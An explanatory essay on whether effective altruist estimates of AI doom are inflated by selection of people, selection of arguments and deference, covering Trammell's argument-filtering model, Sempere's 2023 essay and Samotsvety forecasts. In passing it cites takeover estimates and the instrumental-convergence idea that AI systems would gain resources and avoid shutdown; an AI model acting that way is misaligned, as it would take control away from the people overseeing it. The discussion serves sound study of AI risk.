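# Selection Effects and Correlated Reasoning as a Critique of Effective Altruist Estimates of AI Doom

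## What the critique claims and which estimates it targets

Effective altruism is a social movement, begun around 2010, whose members use evidence and argument to decide how their money and careers can do the most good. Many support global health charities or animal welfare. Others have concluded that advanced artificial intelligence may be the gravest danger of the century. They fund, staff and read much of the research on AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from causing disasters or escaping human control. That field also draws on the rationalists, the writers and readers around the website LessWrong, who were debating the dangers of AI years before chatbots made the subject familiar. These groups overlap heavily, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area.

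Effective altruists who worry about AI often state a P(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. When hundreds of clever people have studied the question and most of them give high probabilities, newcomers, donors and journalists treat their agreement as evidence in its own right. Some forecasters inside the movement think this is a mistake, because the people giving the numbers chose to join, heard a lopsided set of arguments, and learned much of what they believe from one another.

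### How far the estimates differ

The critique targets very high estimates. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote that he was uneasy about estimates such as 80% doom by 2070. He had recently met someone at an effective altruist social event who said 96%. His own estimate was around 10%.

If selection and deference accounted for the whole gap between a 10% estimate and an 80% estimate, they would have to inflate the odds 36-fold, from 1:9 to 4:1. Many moderate members of the movement settle on roughly 5% for this century, and moving from 5% to 10% only about doubles the odds. A modest distortion could therefore matter a good deal for the moderate estimates and still fall far short of explaining the extreme ones.

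People closer to the centre of the field give estimates above 5%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities answered a survey before a summit. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was 34%, which indicates that some very high answers pulled the average up.

The event in that question matters as much as the percentage. Disempowerment means that people lose control of the future, perhaps without dying. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of small polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew 21 answers about the meaning of "doom", and about 80% of respondents did not count disempowerment. The sample was small and self-selected, but Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, found the same ambiguity among better-known people. Some mean literal extinction,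 while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

A single person's answers can vary widely for this reason alone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, published a whole set of estimates in 2023. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces them:

| Event | Probability | Parts |
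|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% by later systems that those AIs build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

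Someone could accurately quote Christiano's "P(doom)" as either 20% or 46%, depending on which outcome they count as doom. A reader who compared his 20% with another person's estimate for the outcome he puts at 46% would see a disagreement that does not exist.

Different deadlines also make estimates hard to compare. In one survey of the field, the same participants gave a median estimate of 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI with no date attached and 5% for one within 50 years. The most discussed statement of 2026 has a much shorter horizon. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Harford (2026), *The problem with P(doom)*). Hubinger also judged current risks low, as Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance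 of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported. Hubinger's figure is more alarming than Sempere's 10%, though the numbers are close, because a risk of 10% in every decade would add up to about 37% by 2070. The risk may well be concentrated around the arrival of the most powerful systems, which would make the total lower, but Hubinger's figure would still be the more alarming.

Christiano's recent statements add a further complication, because some of his numbers are conditional. Opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" and nobody could effectively stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is a less severe outcome than Hubinger's. A week later, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview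 *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put takeover at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly higher if developers pressed ahead at full speed without precautions. The figure of nearly 50% over three years in EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) also assumes that the companies take no proactive steps, so it is not his overall estimate.

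A large disagreement remains even after accounting for differences in the events, dates and conditions that the estimates cover. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of various AI disasters. Its participants include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for research on forecasting accuracy. The AI forecasters give a less than 5% chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people by 2050. Their estimate should be higher than Hubinger's, because killing everyone would include killing a billion people and 2050 is later than Hubinger's deadline, but it is less than half as high.

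Few of the people giving these estimates claim much precision for them. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, has put the figure at 10% to 20%, and told CNN, according to Scribner, that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". The less firm an estimate is, the more a person's company and reading habits can shape it, and the critique is about that influence.

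### Three separate claims

The echo chamber critique contains at least three separate claims, and a person can believe any one of them without the others. Critics and defenders both tend to treat them as a single claim.

Selection of people occurs when those who join a group or answer a question differ in their views from those who left or never came. If a hundred people try a restaurant in its first month and only the thirty who like it return, an owner who asks the regulars about the food will hear only praise, all of it sincere. Similarly, people who hear the case for AI catastrophe and find it absurd rarely make a career in AI safety, so surveys of AI safety researchers mostly miss them. The February 2026 figures passed through several such filters, since respondents had to enter the field, attend the summit, answer the questions and agree to publication.

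Selection of people raises the average risk estimate in a community that formed around a danger, but it can lower the average in other groups. Engineers who thought AI was likely to kill everyone may have declined to build it, in which case a poll of the remaining engineers would give too low an estimate. A critic who cites selection in one group also has to consider how it affected the comparison group.

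The second claim, selection of arguments, is that more effort goes into finding and spreading arguments for one side, so the visible balance of arguments differs from the true one. A house seller's brochure, for example, may contain only true statements and still omit the damp in the cellar. Sempere holds that a small, intelligent community has spent significant time producing convincing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community has put the same effort into counterarguments.

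The selection of arguments could mislead even a reader with no prior leaning. A randomly chosen juror who read everything written on the subject would still be weighing arguments that one side produced. Careful reading does not help much, because the missing counterarguments were never written. The selection of people and the selection of arguments also reinforce each other, since people who leave the subject don't develop the counterarguments they might have worked out had they stayed.

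Dependence is a separate issue. If three colleagues tell you that a meeting has moved to four o'clock, but all three heard it from the same person, they will all be wrong if she misread an email. Their reports are correlated, and so are estimates of AI risk when they tend to err together because they share sources, methods or deference. Deference means adopting another person's estimate, or moving towards it, because that person holds it. The effective number of opinions is the number of fully independent opinions that would carry as much information as the actual set, which is close to one for the three colleagues.

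Hubinger's post contains a small example. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that Hubinger posted after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns, and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" before giving a personal figure. Readers can infer from the "we" that several people at one company share the belief, but not how many of them reached it independently.

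A community that copies one mistaken thinker could underestimate the risk from AI as easily as overestimate it. If AI safety researchers read the same texts, their estimates should count as fewer independent opinions, but they aren't necessarily too high. To argue that they are too high, a critic also needs one of the two selection claims or a separate argument that the shared source was wrong.

### Independent impressions and all-things-considered estimates

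Deference is hard to see from outside because a reported number can be either an independent impression or an all-things-considered estimate. An independent impression is the estimate a person would give from the arguments alone. An all-things-considered estimate also takes into account others' opinions and the person's doubts about their own reasoning.

Suppose Ana and Ben each study the case for human extinction from AI by 2100 and form independent impressions, Ana's being 20% and Ben's 4%. They then compare notes, decide that neither is the better judge, and average their estimates, so each now believes 12%. This is sensible, and 12% is the right number for either of them to act on. But an outsider who polls them will hear "12%" twice and may think that two investigations reached the same answer, when their results differed by a factor of five.

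The average is unchanged in this case, since 20 and 4 also average to 12, but one-sided deference would change it. Suppose Ben moves to 12% out of respect for Ana, while Ana, who is famous and has never heard of Ben, stays at 20%. The poll now averages 16%, which gives Ana's impression three-quarters of the weight and Ben's one quarter, although the poll appears to count them equally. If Ana later reads Ben's 12% and mistakes it for an independent opinion, she may unknowingly count her own view twice and move to 16%, whereas weighting the two impressions equally would have taken her to 12%.

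Deference can push a community's estimates up or down, depending on who defers to whom. It pushes them up when the most admired people hold the highest estimates. Asking for independent impressions would help, though people cannot always say what they would have thought without hearing other people's views. Doubts about one's own reasoning are easier to separate out, and they need not involve other people. Sempere distinguishes the probability a model yields from the one a forecaster should hold after allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. His weak impression was that some of the most alarmed people skip that step.

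### What the critique can and cannot do

The critique of AI doom estimates can remove the evidential weight of agreement, but it cannot show that the estimate is false. The philosopher John Pollock called this kind of consideration an undercutting defeater. In his standard example, an object looks red to you, and you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it. You lose your reason for believing the object is red, but it may still be red. If someone you trust told you the object was white, you would instead have evidence against your belief. One of the forecasters whose discussion Sempere quotes concedes that the selection effect "doesn't mean the view in question is wrong".

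The critique gives readers a reason to discount AI safety researchers' agreement about extinction, but not to treat it as evidence against extinction. Suppose a reader who has weighed only the arguments puts human extinction from AI by 2070 at 3%, or odds of 3 to 97. The reader then learns that most AI safety researchers give far higher figures, and judges this agreement eight times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in a safe one. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise to 24 to 97, or about 20%. The reader next learns how the community recruits and what it reads, and concludes that the researchers would have agreed almost as readily in a safe world. The multiplier falls from 8 to perhaps 1.2, and the estimate falls to 3.6%. A multiplier of exactly 1 would return it to 3%. The agreement could lower the estimate further only if the reader thought researchers were more likely to agree in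 a safe world, and nothing in the critique supports that.

How much a person should revise their estimate therefore depends on how they reached it. If the researchers' agreement turns out to be worthless as evidence, someone whose 20% came mostly from respect for them should lower it substantially, but someone who worked through the arguments and gave no weight to anyone's opinion need not change it for that reason.

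Selection of arguments complicates this second case because it affects which arguments people draw on when forming their independent impressions. A reader who suspects that good counterarguments are missing has some reason to lower the estimate before seeing any of them, though it is hard to say by how much. The missing arguments could be important if sceptics have barely started looking, but they are probably minor if people on both sides have searched for decades. In either case, the existing arguments still need to be answered on their merits.

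## Philip Trammell's model of who keeps listening to an argument

The economist Philip Trammell described how most people who have spent years on the arguments for a claim could take it seriously even if it is false. Most people who have spent years on the arguments for AI doom do take the danger seriously, which makes the common complaint that sceptics haven't engaged with those arguments sound reasonable. Aird (2020), in *Collection of discussions of epistemic modesty, "Rationalist/EA Exceptionalism", and similar*, dates Trammell's essay, "But Have They Engaged With the Arguments?", to 2019, four years before Sempere's critique. Noosphere89 (2025) quotes the essay's central passage in a LessWrong post that borrows its title, *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*

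### Four rounds of argument

Trammell starts with someone who comes across an uncommon belief and has to decide whether to look into it. His examples are the beliefs that "Sikhism is true" and that AI safety research is the most valuable use of philanthropic money and talent. The person hears a first round of arguments, which seem as compelling as their true strength plus a random error that averages zero, so some people overrate the arguments and others underrate them.

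Listeners who find the first round of arguments too weak leave. Those who find it worth more of their time explain what still bothers them, and the "evangelist" (Trammell's term for whoever is making the case, which could be a search engine) responds with a second round. The process then repeats.

Suppose 1,000 people hear the first round, and every round convinces 60% of those who hear it. Then 600 people go on to the second round, 360 to the third and 216 to the fourth, which convinces 130. All 130 believe the claim. The other 870, 87% of the original audience, left along the way.

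A believer who looks only at people who accepted enough to hear the fourth round will find that 60% of them believe the claim, compared with 13% of everyone who heard the first round. Trammell concludes that most people chosen at random and made to hear all the arguments would not be persuaded.

That conclusion holds in this example if the claim needs every round to succeed, but it may not if the rounds are separate reasons for the same claim, because a strong third argument can make up for a weak first one. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and 1,000 random people sit through all four rounds before judging the total. About 690 accept the claim at the end if each round alone would convince 60% of them, and about 310 do if each would convince 40%. An audience that is free to leave hides much of this difference, so it is useful to run experiments that present the arguments to people who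 didn't seek them out.

### A long chain of plausible steps

Trammell finds another version of the process more disturbing, in which the argument is a long, fuzzy inference and each step seems plausible on its own. Suppose there are ten steps, and 90% of the people who hear each step accept it. Of 1,000 people who start, about 350 accept the whole chain (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A hundred leave at the first step, 90 at the second, 81 at the third and so on, down to 39 at the tenth.

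A believer who argues with any of these sceptics can correctly say that nearly everyone who heard the step the sceptic rejects disagrees with the objection. If the sceptic left at the third step, 810 people heard that step and 729 of them accepted it, including all the sceptics who left later. The sceptics therefore look like a confused minority with ten different complaints, even though they outnumber the believers almost two to one.

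The numbers fit two opposite explanations. All ten steps may be sound, with each hearer having a 10% chance of misjudging any one of them. In that case, 650 people have stopped listening to an argument whose conclusion is true. Or each step may be only 90% likely to be true, which gives the conclusion a 35% chance if the steps are independent and all of them are needed. Each sceptic is then probably wrong about the step she rejected but probably right that the argument fails somewhere. Believers who treat each step as certain can end up nearly certain of a conclusion they ought to doubt.

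Many arguments for AI catastrophe have this structure. *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several of their parts. One is orthogonality, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Another is instrumental convergence, which holds that systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The case also relies on claims about what future AI will be able to do in practice. The commenter worries that effective altruists don't appreciate how qualitative these arguments are, and thinks this is dangerous when combined with selection effects.

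The random error in Trammell's model helps explain why. When an argument is easy to check, most hearers reach the same verdict, so selection has little effect on who remains. Suppose a round falls one unit short of what would convince a hearer who judged it without error. If the errors have a standard deviation of half a unit, about 2% of hearers accept the round anyway. If the standard deviation is two units, 31% do. A weak case therefore keeps more of its audience when its arguments are hard to judge, though a strong case also loses more.

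### How much the remaining believers' agreement is worth

In both versions, the people who stay agree with one another because those who disagreed have left. This happens whether the claim is true or false, so their agreement should not change anyone's estimate. The number of people who left, the step at which they left, and their reasons for leaving are better evidence.

If an argument has four rounds and each convinces 60% of the people still listening, 130 of 1,000 people remain at the end. If each round convinces only 40%, 26 remain. The difference would be obvious if someone had counted the original listeners, but usually nobody has. The weaker argument also produces 130 believers if it starts with about 5,100 listeners, and a visitor who met only the believers could not tell the two groups apart.

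Where people stop accepting an argument can show where it is weak. In the ten-step chain above, each step loses the same percentage of its hearers. Suppose instead that nine steps each convince 98% of hearers and the other convinces only 42%. About 35% of the audience would still accept the whole argument, but most people who heard that one step would have rejected it. Believers could no longer say that each sceptic's objection looks wrong to almost everyone, and they would know which step to re-examine.

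Someone who stops listening to an argument because she found an error gives much more evidence about it than someone who stops because she is busy with work and children. A person who leaves after one round because the conclusion seems absurd is a harder case. She hasn't heard the later arguments, but her sense of what is plausible is still some evidence, and believers ignore it if they consult only people who heard everything. Sikh scholars know the arguments for Sikhism far better than most people do, but few outsiders think everyone else must therefore adopt their conclusions.

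Siding with the majority who left can also be a mistake. Noosphere89 points out that in some fields a few exceptionally able people account for much of the progress. A small group with an extreme view may have understood something that others missed, or it may hold that view because of a selection effect, and outsiders will struggle to tell which. Noosphere89 also quotes a passage suggesting that success depends less on cognitive ability in machine learning than in theoretical physics. If so, the defence that only a few people are clever enough to see the truth is weaker for claims about AI than for claims about physics.

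In Trammell's model, hearers either accept or reject a claim, but the same kind of filter can raise an average P(doom). Suppose 1,000 people study the case for human extinction from AI by 2100. A hundred of them arrive at 30% and the other 900 at 3%, for an average of 5.7%. Half of the more worried group then stay in the field, compared with 5% of the others. The field now contains 50 people at 30% and 45 at 3%, and their average is about 17%.

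In this invented example, selection multiplies the odds implied by the average by about 3.4. That distortion is large, but far smaller than the 36-fold difference in odds between Sempere's 10% and the 80% estimates that troubled him. Selection also cannot create an 80% estimate. Somebody has to reach that figure first, through good reasoning, a large error or deference to someone else.

### When the assumptions fail

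The four-round example assumes that a person's errors in different rounds are independent. In reality, someone who is unusually receptive to one speculative argument about the future will probably be receptive to the next one too. Suppose half of the hearers accept any given round with a probability of 90% and the other half with a probability of 30%. The first round still convinces 60% of the audience overall, but the later rounds go differently:

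| Round | Convinced, if all hearers are alike | People remaining | Convinced, if hearers are mixed | People remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 600 | 60% | 600 |
| 2 | 60% | 360 | 75% | 450 |
| 3 | 60% | 216 | 84% | 378 |
| 4 | 60% | 130 | 88% | 332 |

With the mixed audience, the arguments are no better in the fourth round than in the first. They seem to become more convincing with each round because the less receptive hearers leave. About 99% of the final believers come from the receptive half.

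Whether errors are independent or correlated affects how much weight the believers' judgement deserves on other questions. If errors are independent, the 130 believers' reactions to the four arguments were due to chance, and they will judge a new argument much as anyone else would. If errors are correlated, the believers will also be unusually receptive to the next argument of the same kind, and asking them to reread the old ones won't help much. Receptiveness need not be a fault, and defenders of the community reply that careful readers are more likely to stay.

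Trammell also treats leaving as final, though people do come back to subjects they once dismissed. Suppose everyone who rejects a round hears it once more, with a new random error. A round that convinces 60% on first hearing would then convince 84% in total, and about 500 of the 1,000 people would get through all four. In the weaker case, where each round convinces 40% on first hearing, the number would rise from 26 to 168.

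With enough repetitions, nearly everyone would accept even a weak argument, because only those who reject it hear it again. Second hearings improve people's judgement only if those who accepted the argument also reconsider it. If everyone averages their impressions over many hearings, the random errors tend to cancel, and both believers and sceptics move towards a verdict based on the argument's true strength.

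The believers' unanimity also depends on the sceptics staying away. If 70 of the 870 people who left return to argue, 65% of the 200 people in the conversation believe the claim. If all 870 return, 13% do. An observer could see anything from 13% to 100% agreement, depending on how many sceptics think the subject is worth more of their time. Returning critics can also show the believers where they went wrong.

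AI doom has persistent critics, and reading them made Raemon, another LessWrong user, more worried. Raemon told Noosphere89 that for a while the arguments for AI risk had seemed complex enough for a clever person to make them persuasive even if they were false. Over four years, Raemon read replies from critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, and found that the critics didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for the arguments, but thought that strong selection effects keep that evidence very limited.

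The ten-step chain supports Noosphere89's caution. When 90% of listeners accept each step, believers will think almost any critic is mistaken, whether or not the conclusion is true. Raemon's experience would be stronger evidence if the critics had made errors that people on both sides could recognise, such as attributing to their opponents a claim nobody had made.

### Off-putting claims and general fatigue

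The 2025 discussion also extended the model in two ways. In a Twitter exchange that Noosphere89 copied into the comments, 1a3orn observed that a movement with a weak stage in its case will face fewer contrary arguments at later stages. 1a3orn compared this with advance-fee scams, in which an implausible opening story puts off sceptical people, leaving only those apt to believe the later parts. A leader's rudeness can have a similar effect, because fewer people bother to read the leader's work and followers take the shortage of replies as a sign that nobody can refute it.

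1a3orn did not think this required dishonesty. Belief systems that drive critics away early may last longer than others, whatever their members intend.

If the first of Trammell's four rounds convinced only 20% of hearers, while the other three still convinced 60%, 72 people would hear the fourth round instead of 216, and 29 would reject it instead of 86. If each person who rejects it has a 2% chance of finding and publishing a serious flaw in it, the chance that at least one of them does so would fall from 82% to 44%, even though the fourth round is no better than before.

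The number of believers also falls, from 130 to 43, so the ratio of informed sceptics to believers stays the same. But people who accept an implausible opening are probably more trusting in general, as the comparison with scams suggests, and this calculation leaves that out. If errors are correlated in this way, the weak opening would reduce the share of sceptics in the later rounds as well as their number.

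Talk of superintelligent machines sounded like science fiction to many people before chatbots became common, and that impression may well have driven away able critics of AI safety. It may also have driven away people who would have found the later arguments convincing and helped to improve them. It is hard to say which loss mattered more without knowing who left.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the same post, questioned the idea that people hear arguments in sequence and stop when one of them annoys them. Steiner suggested instead that people engage with all the arguments at different rates and eventually get fed up with the whole case, but did not think this change would make much difference.

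A simple calculation mostly supports this. Suppose the arguments are worthless, so that each is equally likely to give a hearer a favourable or an unfavourable impression of the claim. If people leave after one unfavourable impression, about 63 of 1,000 hearers last through four arguments. If they instead keep a running total of their impressions and leave only when it turns negative, about 273 last through all four, assuming the errors are symmetric. In both versions, everyone who remains has a favourable impression, even though the arguments are worthless. If nobody could leave, about 500 would finish with a favourable impression and 500 with an unfavourable one.

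Steiner's version makes departures harder to interpret. Earlier arguments may have worn down a person's patience before the one that makes them leave, so counting departures at each step would no longer reliably identify the weak argument. Someone who leaves this way may have no single objection, only a sense that the case as a whole is unconvincing, and believers can easily mistake that for a failure to engage.

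## Nuño Sempere's 2023 essay and the Samotsvety discussion

In January 2023, Sempere applied Trammell's idea to a community he knew firsthand. He belonged to Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose members had strong records on public prediction platforms, and had taken part in one of the rationalists' summer camps. He still thought existential risk from AI was important, but he disagreed with people who treated catastrophe as nearly certain. He wrote that a probability of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes was "probably just incorrect, insofar as a probability can be incorrect".

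Sempere admitted several weaknesses at the start. Putting unease into words can produce rationalisations, so he wanted to give some weight to the feeling itself, even if his reasons for it failed. He was also reacting to a worldview he had absorbed, imperfectly, between 2016 and 2019 from LessWrong and groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s. He said that perhaps nobody still held that worldview, and that he was largely arguing with his past self. The essay therefore has less force against someone who reached a high estimate by another route, such as working with recent AI systems.

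### Chains of reasoning with imprecise concepts

Sempere's first reason for doubt was that the case for doom relies on many steps with vague concepts. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Joe Carlsmith had divided the case into six steps and estimated a roughly 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that dividing a risk into steps this way biases the estimate downwards. Sempere thought the estimate might also be low because catastrophe really does require several things to go wrong together, and he wanted to give both explanations some weight. He felt that people around him expected him to treat Soares's reply as conclusive.

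He also pointed out that many of the arguments predate modern machine learning, and he was unsure which of them still applied. He suggested asking separately whether an argument's concepts are sound and how likely doom is if they aren't. For example, a reader might find that an argument implies an 80% chance of doom, be 60% confident that its concepts are sound, and otherwise put doom at 5%. The overall estimate is then 50%. To reach Sempere's own estimate of 10%, the reader's confidence in the concepts would have to fall to about 7%. Moderate doubt about the concepts therefore rules out near-certainty of doom, but a much lower estimate needs further support.

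### Who looks for the counterarguments

Sempere's second ground was that arguments are subject to selection, because far more work goes into the case for danger than into the case against it. This imbalance can arise without dishonesty. A Samotsvety member observed, in a discussion Sempere quoted, that someone who hears the case and puts the risk at one in a million has almost no reason to spend years arguing about it.

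The member expected that sceptics pressed for their reasons would probably give weak arguments, and that people worried about AI would have good rebuttals. But if the sceptics had to spend years improving those arguments, they might become much more competitive.

Some of the most alarmed people had remarked that newcomers each have their own reasons for rejecting the theory, so they can be persuaded, but only in individual conversations. Sempere drew two diagrams to explain why success in these conversations could mislead. One showed the overall balance of arguments for and against, and the other showed a single conversation. In notes under the essay, a reader gave a numerical example in which a sceptic with 20 pieces of evidence against doom loses to someone with 50 pieces for it, although there may be 100 pieces against it in total.

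If five sceptics each bring a different 20 arguments, the community, with its 50, wins all five conversations. It has then heard 100 opposing arguments, twice its own number, but nobody has added them up. The believers remember winning five times, and each sceptic leaves thinking the other side had more arguments.

Adding up objections makes sense only if they are distinct and keep some force after the believers have answered them. Imagine a person who puts human extinction from AI by 2070 at 80% before considering any objections. Each objection, once answered, still divides the odds of extinction by 1.1, which is a small effect. The total effect depends heavily on what the person counts:

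| Objections counted | Odds divided by | Estimate falls from 80% to |
|---|---|---|
| One newcomer's 3 objections | 1.3 | 75% |
| All sceptics' 40 objections, if all are distinct | 45 | 8% |
| The same 40, if they are variations on 5 | 1.6 | 71% |
| The same 40, if the answers refute them completely | 1 | 80% |

In the second row, the uncounted objections are more than enough to account for the 36-fold difference in odds between 80% and Sempere's 10%. In the last two rows, they make little or no difference. Sempere's diagrams therefore show how a large distortion could arise, but measuring it would require collecting the objections, removing the duplicates and judging how strong each remains after the best reply. A full count might also turn up further arguments for doom.

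Sempere suspected that the same filter affects evidence as well as arguments. A community that worries about AI will probably notice and circulate an alarming test result faster than a reassuring one, even if every result it circulates is accurate.

### The comparison with Christian apologists

Sempere quoted several remarks from the Samotsvety discussion without naming the speakers. In the best known, a member compares people who worry about AI with Christian apologists, who defend their religion by argument. The member wrote that apologists, libertarians and Marxists probably all have "a genuine sense of dialectical superiority", because they have rebutted the common objections and their opponents don't know the rebuttals exist. The member added that full-time apologists far outnumber full-time critics of apologetics, so a fair-minded person new to the debate would think Christianity seemed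 to be winning.

Another remark concerned Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God's existence. The speaker had needed some time to work out what the proofs meant, and then why they failed. The speaker said the proofs had still reassured doubting Dominican priests because the topic was complex and hard to grasp. An argument can remain persuasive for a long time if finding its flaw takes more effort than most sympathetic readers will make.

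The comparison works well against the inference that a group is right because it can answer every objection outsiders raise. Traditional Marxists and Christian apologists can both have the experience of doing so, yet they cannot both be right about God. That experience is therefore weak evidence, and people who worry about AI shouldn't rely on it either.

It is a much poorer reason for thinking that AI is safe. Participants in the Samotsvety discussion admitted that defenders of evolution had similar stocks of prepared answers to creationists, and were right. They also conceded that early scientific theories that contradict accepted opinion would look the same, whether or not later work vindicates them. One member imagined a spectrum from evolutionary biology to Time Cube, a notorious crank theory, and placed AI risk somewhere in the range where selection is a significant consideration.

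The member suggested placing a belief on that spectrum by checking whether better-informed people drift towards one side and whether one side's supporters seem to be better thinkers. The first check has the problem Trammell described, because the people who become well informed are mostly those who found the early arguments promising.

The member worried more about the selection effect when the people leaving were careful thinkers. The examples were neuroscientists who doubt that larger neural networks will produce the relevant abilities, machine learning engineers who find progress slow, and policy experts who expect AI to be basically safe by default. These people know things that the AI safety community might not. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so the engineers' objection is less plausible now, but the policy experts' view doesn't depend on slow progress.

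The comparison does not much support sceptics either. Their published arguments could be weak because nobody has spent years improving them, or because AI is dangerous and there is little to say on the other side. Sceptics therefore cannot assume that strong arguments exist but have not yet been written down.

Other Samotsvety members disagreed. Sempere mentioned their counterpoints without quoting them, but some can be guessed from the replies he quoted. One objection seems to have been that the selection argument is too general, because it could apply to almost any belief. Another seems to have named two researchers, Garfinkel and Shah, as sceptics within the field, and to have said that the field gives people some incentive to dissent. The reply was that both researchers still think AI is "a very big deal", so calling them sceptics shows how far the discussion has moved from ordinary educated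 opinion. The field could also reward some dissent and still tend to attract worried people.

These replies are reasonable, but readers of the essay see only one side of the exchange. Sempere's conclusion that the selection argument "packs a whole lot of punch" is his impression, and the discussion produced no estimate of the effect's size.

### The Bay Area, workshops and camps

Sempere's third ground was social pressure. He had noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to think AI is more dangerous. He suspected that the movement's leaders there treated arguments for higher risk and earlier powerful AI as the rational ones, which would give newcomers an incentive to accept those arguments and come up with more like them. He wrote that taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them more likely to accept unusual beliefs, including false ones.

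He gave no figures for these moves, and there are other explanations. People who are already becoming worried about AI have more reason to go to the Bay Area. Once there, they may learn unpublished information from colleagues. AI was also improving quickly in those years, which could have raised their estimates wherever they lived. It would help to compare people who moved with people who turned down similar job offers, using estimates that both groups gave beforehand.

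Sempere's evidence about organised events is more specific. He reproduced a Facebook comment by a cofounder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops meant to improve people's thinking. The cofounder had since left CFAR. According to the comment, a usually hidden purpose of the workshops was to make participants afraid of AI "in a very particular way", and perhaps to draw some of them into projects like MIRI's. The cofounder also accused the staff of deciding what participants needed to hear and of arranging lectures to make them less inclined to object.

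Sempere had seen some of this at ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that CFAR helped organise until 2019. He thought its dynamics were sometimes "a bit more dysfunctional" than those the cofounder described, particularly before 2019, and that long isolation made participants more pliable. After talking with an ESPR instructor, he added a note that the camp had separated from CFAR and been trying to reduce these problems. He thought the correction mattered for the camp's reputation but did not change his main argument.

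This testimony is some evidence, since a cofounder is in a good position to know what an organisation was trying to do. But it is one former insider's account, which Sempere repeated from social media alongside his own memories of one camp. CFAR's purpose also became less hidden over time. The same cofounder described its open turn towards existential risk in 2016 as a move towards honesty, though an incomplete one.

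Neither account records how much anyone's P(doom) changed, which is the larger gap. A workshop can try hard to frighten people and fail, or it can raise their estimates by presenting good arguments. Pressure on participants also can't explain why the organisers were already worried. Many people who give high estimates may never have attended such an event, so the testimony is little evidence about them.

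Sempere used the experience to decide how far to trust particular people. He considers it legitimate to give less weight to an argument when the person making it seems to want control more than truth. That is sensible for someone who learned the case for AI risk at a camp he came to distrust, but someone who read the same case in a book has much less reason to discount it. Sempere called this a personal update and did not necessarily expect it to generalise. He also said he had little contact with other groups that try to persuade people, such as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but his impression was that they had not gone wrong as CFAR had.

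### A division within Samotsvety

Four months earlier, Sempere's own group had published forecasts from 11 members, including him (Samotsvety, 2022). Their combined estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 was 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Individual estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The five members who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before joining the group had a combined estimate of 14%.

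The 11 include those five, so the two kinds of member differed by more than the published figures suggest. Working backwards gives roughly 40% for the other six, or about four times the odds the five gave. The five were less worried that AI would take over, but they gave transformative AI by 2100 a slightly higher chance than the whole group did, at 86% compared with 81%. The difference therefore did not come from the other six expecting faster progress.

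That is roughly the pattern to expect if selection or social pressure raised estimates of danger, and a fourfold difference in odds is substantial. The same pattern would appear if the more engaged members had studied the danger for longer. The smaller group had only five people, so one unusual forecaster could change the result a good deal.

The five had also discussed Carlsmith's report with the rest of the group, section by section over several weeks. Most of the forecasters had read or skimmed it, and several of the five had since become more involved in effective altruism. Their estimates are therefore correlated with the others', but it is unclear whether the influence raised or lowered them. Carlsmith's original 5% may have pulled some of them down. The member who organised the survey had expected a great deal of scepticism about the report, but almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance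 of AI disempowering humanity by 2070.

### Sempere's own estimates

Sempere put the chance that "advanced-power-seeking AI systems" would be possible and affordable to build by 2070 at around 40%, and the chance of doom at around 10%. If all the danger comes from such systems, these estimates imply about a 25% chance of doom once the systems are feasible. Carlsmith put feasibility at 65%, according to *AI probability trees Joe Carlsmith 2022*, and his original 5% estimate for catastrophe implies about an 8% chance once the systems are feasible. Sempere's implied risk from feasible systems was therefore about three times that in the original version of the report whose low estimate he defended, though Carlsmith later raised his catastrophe estimate to above 10%.

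The comparison is rough because the two questions differ. Carlsmith asked about systems with advanced abilities that make plans and understand how power works, and he considered whether they would seek power in a later step of his argument. Taken literally, Sempere's wording describes a narrower class of systems, so a lower figure would be natural.

His 40% nonetheless explains a large part of his disagreement with people who say 80% by 2070. Anyone who thinks there is only a 40% chance that the dangerous systems will be feasible by 2070 cannot put the chance of doom from them by then above 40%, however dangerous they would be. Going from 80% to 40% divides the odds by six, and going from 40% to 10% does so again. At least one of these steps is about when the technology will arrive, so selection could account for it only by distorting people's views on timing as well as danger.

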